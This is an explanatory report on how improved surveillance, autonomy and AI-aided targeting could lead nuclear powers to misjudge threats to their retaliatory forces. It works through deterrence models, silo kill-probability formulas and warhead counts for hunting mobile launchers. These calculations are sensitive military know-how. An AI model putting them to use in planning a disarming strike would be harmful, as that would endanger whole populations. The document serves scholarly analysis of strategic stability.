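# How better surveillance and autonomous systems can lead nuclear powers to misjudge threats to their second-strike forces

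## What a second-strike force is, and the ways its owner can misjudge the danger

A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a country that has already absorbed an enemy's first attack. A country's retaliatory force consists of the weapons, crews and communications it relies on to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence depends on this force because a government that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack, however much damage it could do by striking first. A disarming strike, which much of the literature calls "counterforce", is an attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can fire them. Survivability is the share of a retaliatory force that would remain usable after such an attack.

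Disarming a nuclear power is very hard, which Daryl Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, attributes to the weapons' physical characteristics. They are small and easy to hide, and each is so destructive that an attacker has to find nearly all of them. Missile defences are imperfect, so the surviving weapons would probably get through. An attacker that destroys 95 of 100 warheads has still failed if it cannot bear the damage the other five would do.

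Optimists and pessimists, in Press's account, have long disagreed about whether five is enough to deter. The optimists think that even a small chance of terrible retaliation will stop most rational attackers, and that threatening a couple of cities is plenty. The pessimists answer that deterrence has to work against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war, so retaliation must be both assured and large. Nearly all governments have sided with the pessimists about their own forces. China was the exception for years, but Press thinks it is now building an assured force too. Two officials can therefore agree on every fact about a force and still disagree about whether it is in danger.

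### Hardening, hiding and numbers

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Press describe three ways of protecting nuclear weapons. Hardening means putting them in reinforced silos or bunkers. Hiding means keeping them out of sight and on the move, either on mobile launchers (vehicles that carry and fire missiles) or in nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). Numbers means owning so many weapons, of such different kinds, that no attacker could expect to destroy them all. Accurate warheads weaken hardening, and better sensors weaken hiding. The cuts in arsenals since the Cold War have weakened the protection of numbers because they leave an attacker fewer targets.

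A count of weapons is therefore a poor guide to safety. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, remarks that 200 bombers safe against attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that have only a 10 percent chance of surviving. That comparison holds only on average. If the 2,000 bombers face independent risks, about 200 will survive. If they all depend on one secret, such as a hiding routine, there is a 90 percent chance that the enemy has worked it out and none will survive. Hidden forces can face this second kind of risk. An analyst can at least calculate the likely losses for weapons in fixed sites, but the owner of a hidden force may not know that the enemy has discovered its secret.

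### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

Surviving the attack is only part of the job. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, at a time when most commentators thought that nuclear weapons on both sides made war nearly impossible. One of them had argued that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that, even if the bombers sat at ten separate points in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one of them surviving was about one in a million. What deters, in his argument, is the ability to strike back in spite of an attack, and a weapons system has that ability only if it can clear six hurdles:

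1. operate steadily in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without dangerous accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it to the weapons;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
5. get past active defences, which then meant fighters and surface-to-air missiles;
6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

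Wohlstetter wrote that "a system must get over all six" hurdles, and that clearing one often makes another harder to clear. The Polaris missile submarine, then in development, looked good at the second hurdle, surviving an attack, because it was mobile and concealed. It looked much worse at the third, receiving the order to retaliate, because an enemy could jam long-distance radio or destroy the communication centres. Missiles on truck convoys would be harder to hit, but they would raise the risk of accidents and alarm the countries whose roads they used. An owner also could not keep spreading out its bases indefinitely, because a missile costing sixteen million dollars might destroy a bomber squadron costing half a billion over five years.

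A weapon with a 90 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles would clear all five only about 59 percent of the time, assuming the chances are independent. A sensible enemy would look for the hurdle the weapon was least likely to clear and try to make it harder. Fuel was mainly a problem for bombers and matters much less now, while communications matter more. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote in *War and Misperception* (1988) that scholars had long thought the weapons themselves fairly safe, but had come to see that the systems for commanding them were not. An owner that correctly believes its submarines are well hidden can therefore still be wrong to think it could retaliate.

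Wohlstetter also warned his American readers against taking comfort from the uncertainty in all these estimates: "It is important not to confuse our uncertainty with his." An attacker knows how accurate its own missiles are and chooses when to strike. Knowledge about sensors is uneven in the same way. A government hunting submarines knows how well its equipment performs in trials, but not how many boats it has missed. The government that owns the boats knows where they are, but not whether anyone is following them, and each government keeps what it knows secret from the other.

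### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Vulnerable forces are dangerous even between governments that would both prefer peace. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether mutual suspicion alone could push two rational players into war. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

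The model behind the story is simple. Each side gets a payoff of 1 if nobody attacks and 0 if both attack at once. A side that achieves surprise gets *h* and its victim gets minus *h*, with *h* below 1 so that both prefer peace. There is also some probability *P* that the other side will attack when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake. Attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h* on average, and holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*. Holding back is the better choice as long as

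*P* < 1 − *h*.

With *h* at 0.5, a player should tolerate any risk of attack up to 50 percent. Schelling had expected fear to multiply, but in this version it does not. If the basic risk is under the limit for both players, neither attacks, and the extra layers of "he thinks we think" don't change that. If it is over the limit for either one, both attack.

The value of *h* depends on how likely the forces are to survive an attack. When both are sure to survive, a surprise attack gains nothing over a simultaneous war, so *h* is zero and nothing short of certainty that the enemy will attack justifies going first. When *h* is 0.9, a suspicion of just over 10 percent is enough. For unequal rivals, Schelling gives a more general test: holding back is the better choice only while the odds of an enemy attack are below the loss from attacking by mistake divided by the loss from wrongly holding back.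 A weak power might gain very little by shooting first, but if it believes that waiting would mean losing its whole force, the loss from wrongly holding back is large, and even modest odds of an enemy attack can justify striking first.

Fear does multiply once the players are nervous or depend on imperfect warning. A radar crew can miss an attacking plane or mistake a seagull for one. With a given system, reacting on less evidence makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. A government that grows more worried will accept less evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake and gives its rival reason to lower its own standard. In Schelling's model, the spiral settles only if the two reactions are weak enough. Each reaction is measured by how much one side's false-alarm risk rises for a given rise in the other's, and the product of the two figures must be less than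 1. False alarms matter most for a country that plans to launch on warning, that is, to fire after sensors report an attack but before it lands.

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. Equal numbers of weapons do not guarantee it. Wohlstetter and Schelling both compare its absence to a gun duel in a Western, where each man can kill the other and the one who draws first may be the only survivor. Schelling writes that if both men were certain to live long enough to shoot back, neither would gain much by drawing early, and both could wait to see whether an alarm was false.

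### What the owner can get wrong

Real governments have to guess at *P* and *h*, which Schelling's players can see, so they can misperceive the danger. Jervis uses "misperception" broadly, to cover inaccurate inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudgments of how others will react. For the owner of a retaliatory force, it helps to separate errors about what the enemy can do, what it intends, and what is happening now. Suppose an uncrewed vessel appears near a submarine base. The government has to judge whether such vessels can follow a submarine out to sea, whether the rival wants to attack, and whether this vessel is hunting submarines or mapping the seabed. It could get the first two right and still get the third wrong because of a faulty sensor.

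In practice these errors overlap. Jervis argued in an earlier article that decision-makers tend to perceive what they expect, especially when the evidence is ambiguous. Signs of a submarine hunt are usually ambiguous, so a government that already expects an attack will read them as preparation for one. A mistaken belief about a rival's intentions may also become true. If each side bases its forecast of war on what it thinks the other is forecasting, one side's wrong belief that war is coming can lead it to put its forces on alert and so persuade the rival that war is coming.

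It is hard to show, even afterwards, that a government misperceived a threat. Jervis points out that only war fully reveals the military balance, and that a state's intentions may stay unclear even when all the records are available. If someone puts the chance of an attack at nine in ten and no attack comes, that does not prove the estimate wrong. Jervis also distinguishes being right from reasoning well. Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office read Hitler correctly soon after the Nazis took power, but it is unclear that he had better evidence than the officials who disagreed with him. Similarly, a safe outcome does not prove that the owner of a second-strike force assessed it well.

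### Four cases

Setting the true condition of the force against the owner's belief gives four cases.

| | Owner believes the force is safe | Owner believes the force is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Force is safe** | Calm. Leaders can wait for better information and ignore doubtful alarms. | False fear. The owner may build more weapons, raise alerts, spread out its forces or fire early, all without need. |
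| **Force is in danger** | False confidence. The owner repairs nothing, and a rival that knows the truth may be tempted to strike. | Justified fear. The owner may act exactly as in false fear, but it has read the danger correctly. |

A state can fear for its second-strike force even when its rival has no weapon that works against it. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND make this point about AI in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), writing that a tracking and targeting system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be destabilising (quoted in Government Executive, 2018). The Government Executive article suggests that North Korea could then decide it needs more mobile launchers, and Russia that it needs weapons that are harder to detect, such as an autonomous nuclear torpedo.

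It is less certain that fear leads to early use. Jervis draws on experiments in which most people choose a 20 percent chance of losing $55 over a sure loss of $10, although the gamble is worse on average. Leaders who believe they will lose their force unless they act face a similar choice. But the same aversion to a sure loss can hold them back if they think a first strike would bring certain retaliation and waiting leaves some chance of peace. Jervis also allows that unjustified fear has a use, since leaders who think crises are uncontrollable will be slower to start one.

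An owner that wrongly believes its force is safe does not panic, which has some value in a crisis. But if it discovers the weakness during a confrontation, it has no time to dig new shelters or change patrol routes, and its false confidence becomes justified fear within hours.

Justified fear is arguably the most dangerous of the four cases, but it is not a misperception, and better information will not remove it. The owner needs either a force that can survive or a rival that gives up some of its ability to attack. If reassurance persuaded a government whose force really is exposed, it would only replace justified fear with false confidence.

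The rival can also be mistaken, and a government that wrongly believes it can disarm its enemy is dangerous even if the enemy's force is perfectly safe. Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes "hype periods" early in the life of a technology, when users overestimate how well it works, and later "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. Hype about a tracking system could give both its user false confidence in an attack and its target a false fear of one.

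### What ISR and autonomy mean here

ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) means finding, identifying and following military targets. Autonomy is the ability of a vehicle or sensor to move, search or sort what it detects with little human direction. A drone that a pilot steers from a distant base is uncrewed but not very autonomous. Press's examples of the newer tools include long-endurance drones circling outside enemy airspace, uncrewed submersibles, unattended ground sensors that pick up vibration or sound, and radar satellites. He stresses the change from snapshots to continuous streams of data, which show an opponent's habits in peacetime and may help to follow its forces in a war. AI sorts the data and looks for launchers or submarines against the background noise.

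Analysts disagree about how well this works against a force that is trying to hide, partly because AI may also help with deception. But Press observes that even the sceptics concede that the operators of nuclear forces will feel less confident that those forces would survive. If so, operators could lose confidence before their forces actually become more vulnerable. Horowitz expects that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its own nuclear systems, though he grants that the evidence is still thin. None of this requires a machine to decide on war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to hand over that decision, and that AI raises the risk through arms racing, miscalculation and pressure to act quickly.

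### The questions an assessor must answer

The order matters, because nobody can call a fear false before working out how safe the force is.

1. How many weapons in silos and other fixed sites would survive the best attack the rival could mount?
2. Could the rival find the mobile launchers and missile submarines, and keep track of nearly all of them at the same time?
3. Would an order to retaliate get through, and would enough of the surviving weapons reach their targets?
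4. What does the owner believe about each of these points, on what evidence, and how much retaliation does it consider enough?
5. What does the owner think the rival intends, and how did it read ambiguous signs in past war scares?
6. What is happening near the force now that the owner could mistake for the start of a disarming strike?
7. How many minutes would its leaders have to check a warning, and how far would they depend on machines to do it?
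8. Which of the four cases does this add up to, and would the proposed remedy help in that case or make it worse?

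## Working out how many weapons in fixed sites would survive an attack

Silos are the easiest part of a retaliatory force to assess, because they cannot move and a rival usually knows where they are. A silo is a shaft of concrete and steel with an armoured door level with the ground. Whether the missile inside survives depends on how much blast the silo can withstand and on whether the attacking warhead works, how powerful it is and how close it lands.

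### One silo

*Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (Snyder, 2024) sets out the standard formulas. The steps below apply them to Press's example of an American Minuteman III, a land-based intercontinental missile, attacking a Russian silo.

1. Choose the silo's hardness, meaning the peak blast pressure it can withstand. Press assumes 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi).
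2. Find the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the silo. For a surface burst, the pressure in psi is roughly 3,300(*Y*/*r*³) + 192√(*Y*/*r*³), where *Y* is the yield in megatons and *r* the distance in thousands of feet. Press's warhead has a yield of 335 kilotons, which gives a lethal radius of about 223 metres.
3. Find the median miss distance, which the literature calls "circular error probable" or CEP. Half of all warheads land closer to the target than this and half land farther away. Press uses 183 metres for 1985 and about 120 metres for the current missile.
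4. Calculate the chance that one working warhead destroys the silo: *P* = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²). The answer is 64 percent with 1985 accuracy and 91 percent with modern accuracy.
5. Multiply by reliability, the chance that the missile and warhead work.
6. For *N* warheads, raise the chance that one fails to destroy the silo to the power *N*, and subtract the result from 1.

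Two perfectly reliable warheads would destroy their target 87 percent of the time with the older accuracy and 99 percent with the newer. Press's figures are lower, at about 79 and 96 percent. Press states the hardness, yield and miss distances but not the reliability, which has to be inferred. A reliability of 85 percent nearly reproduces Press's figures, giving 79 and 95 percent.

Another reconstruction fits Press's figures even better. The figures come from Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, that article estimates that about a quarter of American land-based missiles would have missed a silo in 1985 and that none would miss today, though some would still fail. If one warhead in five fails and the rest all hit, at least one of two warheads hits the silo exactly 96 percent of the time. On this reading, better accuracy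 cannot raise that figure because reliability limits it, but adding a third warhead would raise it to 99.2 percent.

Until recently, aiming a third warhead at a silo was of little use because of fratricide, in which one warhead's explosion destroys or deflects the next one to arrive. The worst case for an attacker is a near miss, which leaves the silo standing and can stop the warheads that follow. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy largely removes this problem, because a warhead that works destroys the silo and one that fails to explode does not disturb the next. Press thinks this change has received too little attention, since it makes complete disarming strikes on large sets of targets possible for the first time since the 1950s.

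### Which inputs matter most

Accuracy matters much more than yield. The lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield, so halving the miss distance does as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Press puts the miss distance of the best American ballistic missile at 183 metres in the mid-1980s, and the average at 90 to 120 metres by 2010. Press also gives a recent figure of about 60 metres, but the warheads do not necessarily land closer. That figure reflects new fuzes that adjust the height of the explosion, which help about as much as a 40 percent improvement in accuracy would. Submarine missiles have improved the most. Lieber and Press's Belfer Center brief puts the chance of a single submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo at 9 percent in 1985 and about 90 percent by 2017.

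The silo's hardness is less certain, because its owner keeps it secret. Leitenberg (2026), in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, notes that a missile with moderate accuracy and yield may threaten a 300 psi silo but not one hardened to 2,000 psi. The formulas give a 335-kiloton warhead with a median miss of 500 metres a 50 percent chance of destroying the weaker silo and a 17 percent chance of destroying the stronger one. Snyder believes that the hardest Russian and Chinese silos withstand only about 1,500 psi, half of what Press assumes, which would make Press's assumption generous to the defender. He gives a single modern Minuteman warhead a 96 percent chance of destroying a 1,500 psi silo, before allowing for failures.

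Hardness is also a simplification. Pressure from a larger explosion lasts longer and does more damage, so a silo might survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton explosion but not from a one-megaton explosion. Soil and groundwater vary from site to site too. The US Defense Intelligence Agency therefore gives a silo some chance of surviving inside the lethal radius and some chance of being destroyed outside it. Snyder reports that scholars who compared the two methods found that the simple one gave about the same number of surviving silos or slightly fewer.

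Bad estimates of the enemy's forces can do more harm than any of this. In 1976 Paul Nitze, a former American arms negotiator, used these formulas to argue that a Soviet first strike could soon threaten America's land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that the Soviet Union was then adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, and that some intelligence estimates projected it would have 14,000 by the mid-1980s. Critics soon found that Nitze had left out important factors. The formulas were sound, but the American officials who relied on them were using exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile capabilities, and Snyder cites Podvig's later work as showing that this made their fear unjustified.

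Snyder's main finding is that non-nuclear cruise missiles may now threaten silos as well. An American Tomahawk could burrow into the soil and explode beside the shaft, and the shock through the ground would wreck the missile inside. Its lethal radius against a 1,500 psi silo is only about 9 metres, but the US government says its precision weapons have a median miss under 3 metres. Snyder calculates a kill probability of 99.8 percent for a median miss of 3 metres, falling to 80 percent on the least favourable assumptions. For the JASSM, a smaller air-launched missile, the figures are 92 and 59 percent. These probabilities apply only to missiles that reach the silo, and Snyder leaves open how many would get past air defences or stay accurate without satellite navigation.

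### A hundred silos

An attacker with a high chance of destroying each silo can still have a low chance of destroying them all. If it strikes 100 silos and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each silo | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that at least five survive |
|---|---|---|---|
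| 79% | 21 | effectively zero | almost certain |
| 96% | 4 | 1.7% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | effectively zero |

Raising the chance of destroying each weapon from 96 to 99 percent cuts the expected survivors from four to one and makes a completely successful attack about twenty times more likely. Describing the enemy's missiles as "slightly better" could therefore badly mislead the weapons' owner.

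The same arithmetic can be used to check Lieber and Press's bolder claim that plausible strikes could eliminate an arsenal of 200 hardened silos. If each submarine warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, after accounting for failures, firing two at each silo would leave two silos intact on average and give the attacker only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. Firing three at each would raise that chance to 82 percent but would require 600 warheads for the silos alone.

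The attacker would also need to know where every silo is. If it has missed three, at least three missiles survive, however accurate its warheads are. This hardly matters for American and Russian silos, because the two governments exchanged coordinates under past arms control treaties. China has preferred to hide its silos. The calculation also assumes that the missiles are still in the ground when the warheads arrive, which may not be true if the country under attack launches on warning.

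If each surviving weapon has only a 50 percent chance of both receiving its orders and getting past any missile defences to its target, the chance that no retaliatory strike lands is 13 percent after the 96 percent attack and 61 percent after the 99 percent attack.

### Faults that many weapons share

The table depends heavily on the outcomes being independent, and they may not be, because the attacking missiles share designs, software and maps. Snyder points out that the standard formula assumes no systematic bias, which is an error that pushes every shot off in the same direction. A flaw in the fuze design or a wrong belief about how hard the silos are could ruin a whole attack.

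If the 96 percent case includes a 2 percent chance that a shared fault makes every shot fail, each shot must succeed slightly more often without the fault to keep the average at 96 percent. The expected number of survivors is still four, but the chance that none survives rises from 1.7 to about 12 percent, and there is now a 2 percent chance that all 100 survive. If every shot succeeds or fails together, as with Schelling's bombers that all depended on one secret, there is a 96 percent chance of no survivors.

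This should make both governments less confident. An attacker that tests missiles one at a time cannot find faults that appear only in a mass launch. A defending government reassured that four of its weapons would survive on average may still face a high risk that none would.

Shared causes of failure also reduce the benefit of aiming a second warhead at a silo. If both warheads are on the same missile and it fails at launch, neither reaches the silo. An attacker can reduce this risk by using warheads from different missiles, or better still from different types of missile.

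War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* modelled four Russian attacks on America's silos, assuming that every Russian missile worked and that there was no fratricide. The smallest attack left 205 missiles, just over half the force, and the largest left 102, each give or take nine. That margin is about what chance would produce if each of the roughly 400 silos survived or was destroyed independently, so it probably understates the real uncertainty. The United States would also keep about 1,000 warheads on submarines, so losing most of its silos would leave it far from disarmed. According to Snyder, Washington argued for years during the Cold War about protecting its silos but did nothing significant, partly because the rest of its arsenal was not exposed in the same way.

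### Wu's model of China's forces

China has been in a weaker position. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese political scientist and former missile engineer, built a simplified nuclear exchange model, which estimates a defender's ability to strike back after an attack on its nuclear force. Wu applied it to hypothetical attacks on China by the Soviet Union in 1984 and by the United States in 2000 and 2010. China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases, and Wu concludes that China's standard for effective deterrence must be very low.

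Calculations of silo hardness leave out much of the weakness in China's missile force, which lay in how the missiles were based. *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) explains that many were mobile, but crews kept them in garrisons or underground shelters in peacetime and dispersed them only when war threatened. In a surprise attack, they would be fixed targets. An enemy could trap missiles in a shelter by collapsing its entrance, without destroying the shelter itself. Crews could also fire only from sites they had surveyed beforehand, so a missile might survive the attack but have nowhere to launch from.

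China accepted these risks partly by choice. Wu (2019), in *Merits of Uncertainty*, says that China's leaders put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability and trusted the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Wu also thought it highly unlikely that the United States could reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level. China has since built many new silos, so these results apply less well to its current force.

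### How much retaliation is enough

If China could not count on retaliating, it is unclear what deterred its enemies. Wu's 2013 article compares two standards, one of which is assured retaliation. This means that a country would still have some weapons to strike back with after a surprise attack, even if its force was at its ordinary level of alert. In principle, a country can achieve this with a very large arsenal, quiet submarines always at sea, silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or mobile missiles that keep moving at random. Wu considers launch on warning dangerous because of false alarms, and keeping missiles moving at random very hard in practice.

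The other standard is first-strike uncertainty, which Wu defines as the probability that an attacker would suffer retaliation. The political scientist Devin Hagerty, who introduced the term, thought that a "seed of doubt" in the attacker's mind was enough to deter an attack. Wu is not so sure, because a tiny doubt may deter nobody. The question is then "how uncertain is enough?" Wu also criticises Lieber and Press's earlier argument that the United States could disarm China, because it assumes perfect American intelligence.

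Wu looks for the threshold in history. The Soviet Union threatened China with nuclear weapons in 1969, after China had tested a bomb, which suggests to Wu that the uncertainty was then too low. *Certainty of Uncertainty* dates the change to the mid-1970s, when China deployed the DF-3 missile and both superpowers began to believe it could retaliate. China's leaders became confident only later, when their missile units could launch without outside help. Outsiders could not see that weakness and probably assumed any deployed missile would work. Wu thinks this gap helped stability, because a government that overestimates its rival's force and judges its own accurately has two reasons for restraint.

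History offers some evidence of how many surviving warheads it takes to deter an attack, but it can't settle the question. The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 but did not attack. Even a small doubt about destroying all of China's nuclear weapons may have been enough to deter it, or something else may have stopped it. Ludvik observes that stronger powers have considered disarming small nuclear arsenals several times but have never done it, and credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography. If those factors prevented an attack, we can learn little from these cases about the number of warheads needed.

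Scholars also disagree about which standard China has followed. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, describe its strategy as assured retaliation, whereas Wu says that Chinese leaders only ever expected retaliation to be possible. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warn that advances in American capabilities may put strong pressure on China to enlarge its force or to abandon its strategy for something like launch on warning. If Wu is right, China could tolerate more exposure before doing either.

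Scholars also disagree about whether those advances would enable a state to disarm an opponent. *The end of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of studies that found America's prospects of limiting the damage from retaliation to be "poor and declining", which is hard to reconcile with Lieber and Press's account of a new era.

The two standards lead to opposite conclusions in the 99 percent row of the table. An attack with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 silos leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one missile survives. Under first-strike uncertainty, that is reassuring if the survivor can be fired and gets through, because few leaders would accept a 63 percent chance of losing a city. Under assured retaliation, it is alarming, because the owner has a 37 percent chance of being left with nothing. Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that 5 percent credibility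 of American retaliation would deter the Russians but that reassuring the Europeans took 95 percent. Healey was talking about allies, but the owner of a retaliatory force is in much the same position as those Europeans. A rival could believe it had left the owner with more than enough to deter an attack, while the owner, looking at the same 63 percent, concluded that its force was about to become useless.

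## Judging whether new sensors can find mobile missiles on land

A mobile launcher has almost none of a silo's armour, so it survives only if the attacker cannot work out where it is. That protection begins when it leaves its base. Russia and China usually keep their mobile intercontinental missiles in garrison and would disperse them in a crisis, as Pimpale (2026) notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, an essay on how a lead in AI might make a disarming strike possible. Once they are out, an attacker has to complete five steps for each one:

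1. detect the launcher, which means having a sensor over the right place at the right time;
2. identify it among other heavy vehicles and decoys;
3. keep track of it as it moves;
4. pass its position to whoever aims the weapons;
5. strike before it has gone too far.

As with Wohlstetter's hurdles, the chances of success at each step multiply, so the overall chance can never exceed that of the weakest step. If an attacker detects 97 percent of launchers, identifies 70 percent of those, and has success rates of 90, 95 and 90 percent at the remaining steps, it destroys 52 percent of the force. Perfect detection would raise that only to 54 percent, while identifying 90 percent of detected launchers would raise it to 67 percent. Delays add up, so if analysts need twenty minutes to confirm a sighting, receiving satellite pictures a minute sooner saves little of the total time.

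Estimates of how much of a road network sensors can cover apply only to the first of the five steps. Lieber and Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight well-placed drones could watch about 97 percent of the roads continuously. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, points out that this assumes analysts recognise every launcher the sensors capture. North Korea also would not scatter its launchers at random, and would use the 3 percent of roads the drones could not see if it knew which they were.

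### What a few minutes are worth

Suppose a launcher can drive at 40 km/h in any direction. Five minutes after the last good sighting, it could be anywhere within 3.3 km, an area of about 35 square km. After 30 minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 km, an area of about 1,260 square km, so a delay six times as long makes the search area 36 times as large.

The number of warheads needed to cover these areas depends on the radius within which each one destroys a launcher, which is assumed here. If 5 psi of blast pressure is enough to wreck a launcher or turn it over, the surface-burst formula for silos gives a 335-kiloton warhead a radius of about 2.9 km. The table rounds this up to 3 km and assumes that every warhead works. Because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps, the attacker needs more warheads than dividing the total area by the area of one circle would suggest.

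| Delay | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads to cover the whole area | Warheads if it must stay on one straight road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 35 sq km | 3 | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 140 sq km | 8 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 1,260 sq km | at least 54 | 7 |

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the launcher could withstand 10 psi, the radius would shrink to about 2 km and the 30-minute case would take at least 121 warheads. If instead bad ground limited the launcher to 20 km/h, fewer than 20 would be enough.

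Roads make the biggest difference to how much ground an attacker must cover. The Soviet SS-25, a road-mobile intercontinental missile, weighed more than 100 tons with its vehicle, and Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that only certain roads and areas could bear such a load. Analysts can use images of the land around a base to rule out much of it in advance. A launcher on a road will probably travel along it in one of two directions, and in rough terrain it may be unable to leave the road. However, if the launcher starts at a crossroads with four usable arms, the attacker has to cover about twice as much road as if it started between junctions.

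The delay includes the missile's flight, which takes roughly half an hour for a land-based missile travelling between continents. Even if a country tracked a launcher perfectly until firing such a missile at it, the bottom row of the table would still apply unless the missile could change its aim in flight. Pimpale puts the flight time of a missile fired from a submarine near the coast at under 10 minutes. Aiming adds to the delay. Long and Green report that a 1988 US Air Force analysis found better procedures could cut the time needed to retarget ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. The Air Force later upgraded its equipment to make retargeting faster.

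Across a whole force, these differences determine whether an attack is possible. Destroying 50 dispersed launchers in open country with a 30-minute delay would take at least 2,700 warheads. The United States had just over 1,750 deployed for all purposes in 2019, according to *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019). If each launcher is on a single road and the delay is 10 minutes, 150 warheads would be enough. An owner who plans on the first figure when the second is closer to the truth will be too confident that its launchers would survive, while one who makes the opposite mistake will overestimate the threat to them.

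### The Scud hunt

The best-known attempt to find mobile missiles appears to have failed completely. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 strikes in 43 days against Iraq's launchers for the Scud, a short-range missile. Aircrews reported destroying about eighty launchers, and special forces claimed another twenty or so. In its survey of the war, which Loss quotes, the US Air Force could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single launcher. Most of the objects they hit now appear to have been decoys, or vehicles such as tanker trucks that looked the same as launchers on radar and infrared sensors. The aircraft had reached the area and found something to bomb, so much of the failure was in identifying targets.

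Long and Green think analysts have drawn too much comfort from the failed hunt for Iraq's Scuds. American intelligence had not studied the Scud force before the war and did not know its launch sites or hiding places. The Iraqis used landlines and couriers, which gave eavesdroppers little to intercept. The coalition used conventional bombs, which have to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear warhead does to destroy it. A Scud launcher also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to hide and move. And because the Scuds carried inaccurate conventional warheads and could not reach the United States, American commanders would not risk many aircraft to stop them.

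These are good reasons not to treat Iraq as a forecast, but some are weaker than others. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher whose position is known only roughly, but that doesn't help an attacker who mistakes a tanker truck for a launcher and wastes several warheads on it. The argument about couriers depends on how the missiles' owner chooses to send orders. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear power would rely on couriers, since orders would travel slowly and the missiles would be less secure. A government that feared interception of its orders enough might accept those drawbacks for a few days.

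American forces prepared much more carefully to hunt Scuds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq than they had in 1991. Fifteen intelligence agencies and commands mapped the roads, hiding places and likely launch areas, and divided them into zones for attack. Loss thinks the forces would have done better than in 1991, but no Scuds appeared to test their preparations.

### The search for the SS-25

The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 mobile missile in 1985, and that July a White House directive ordered an urgent programme to attack targets that could move. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), America's eavesdropping service, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. Meeting that standard against 100 launchers could still have left 25 to 50, which would have limited the damage from retaliation but not come close to preventing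 it.

Signals interception was one part of the effort. An SS-25 travelled with a mobile command post, a supply vehicle, a fuel tanker and at least one security vehicle, and their crews might all talk to each other by radio. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) adds that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew, which means more messages. An eavesdropper can locate a transmitter by comparing how its signal reaches several satellites, but only to within several kilometres. An initial error of 5 km would triple the area in the 10-minute row of the table. Decoding the messages is harder but potentially far more useful. If a crew reports that it has reached "Location XYZ", and earlier monitoring has matched that name to a particular clearing, the eavesdropper knows the position almost exactly.

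The other part was a stealthy high-altitude drone, the Advanced Airborne Reconnaissance System, which would have circled over Soviet territory and followed the launchers in real time. It was very expensive, and the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended. A smaller successor, DarkStar, was cancelled in 1998.

Long and Green conclude that the United States had at least some success in tracking Soviet mobile missiles. The public evidence for this is thin. Censors removed two pages on the subject from the NSA history. A Russian officer wrote that the Americans had located the rail-based SS-24 through its radio traffic, but he was citing the Western press, so his account is not independent confirmation. A train is also confined to its tracks, so success against the SS-24 would not prove that the same methods worked on the SS-25. The record does show that the United States spent heavily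 on the problem while outside experts were calling mobile missiles untouchable.

### Radar satellites

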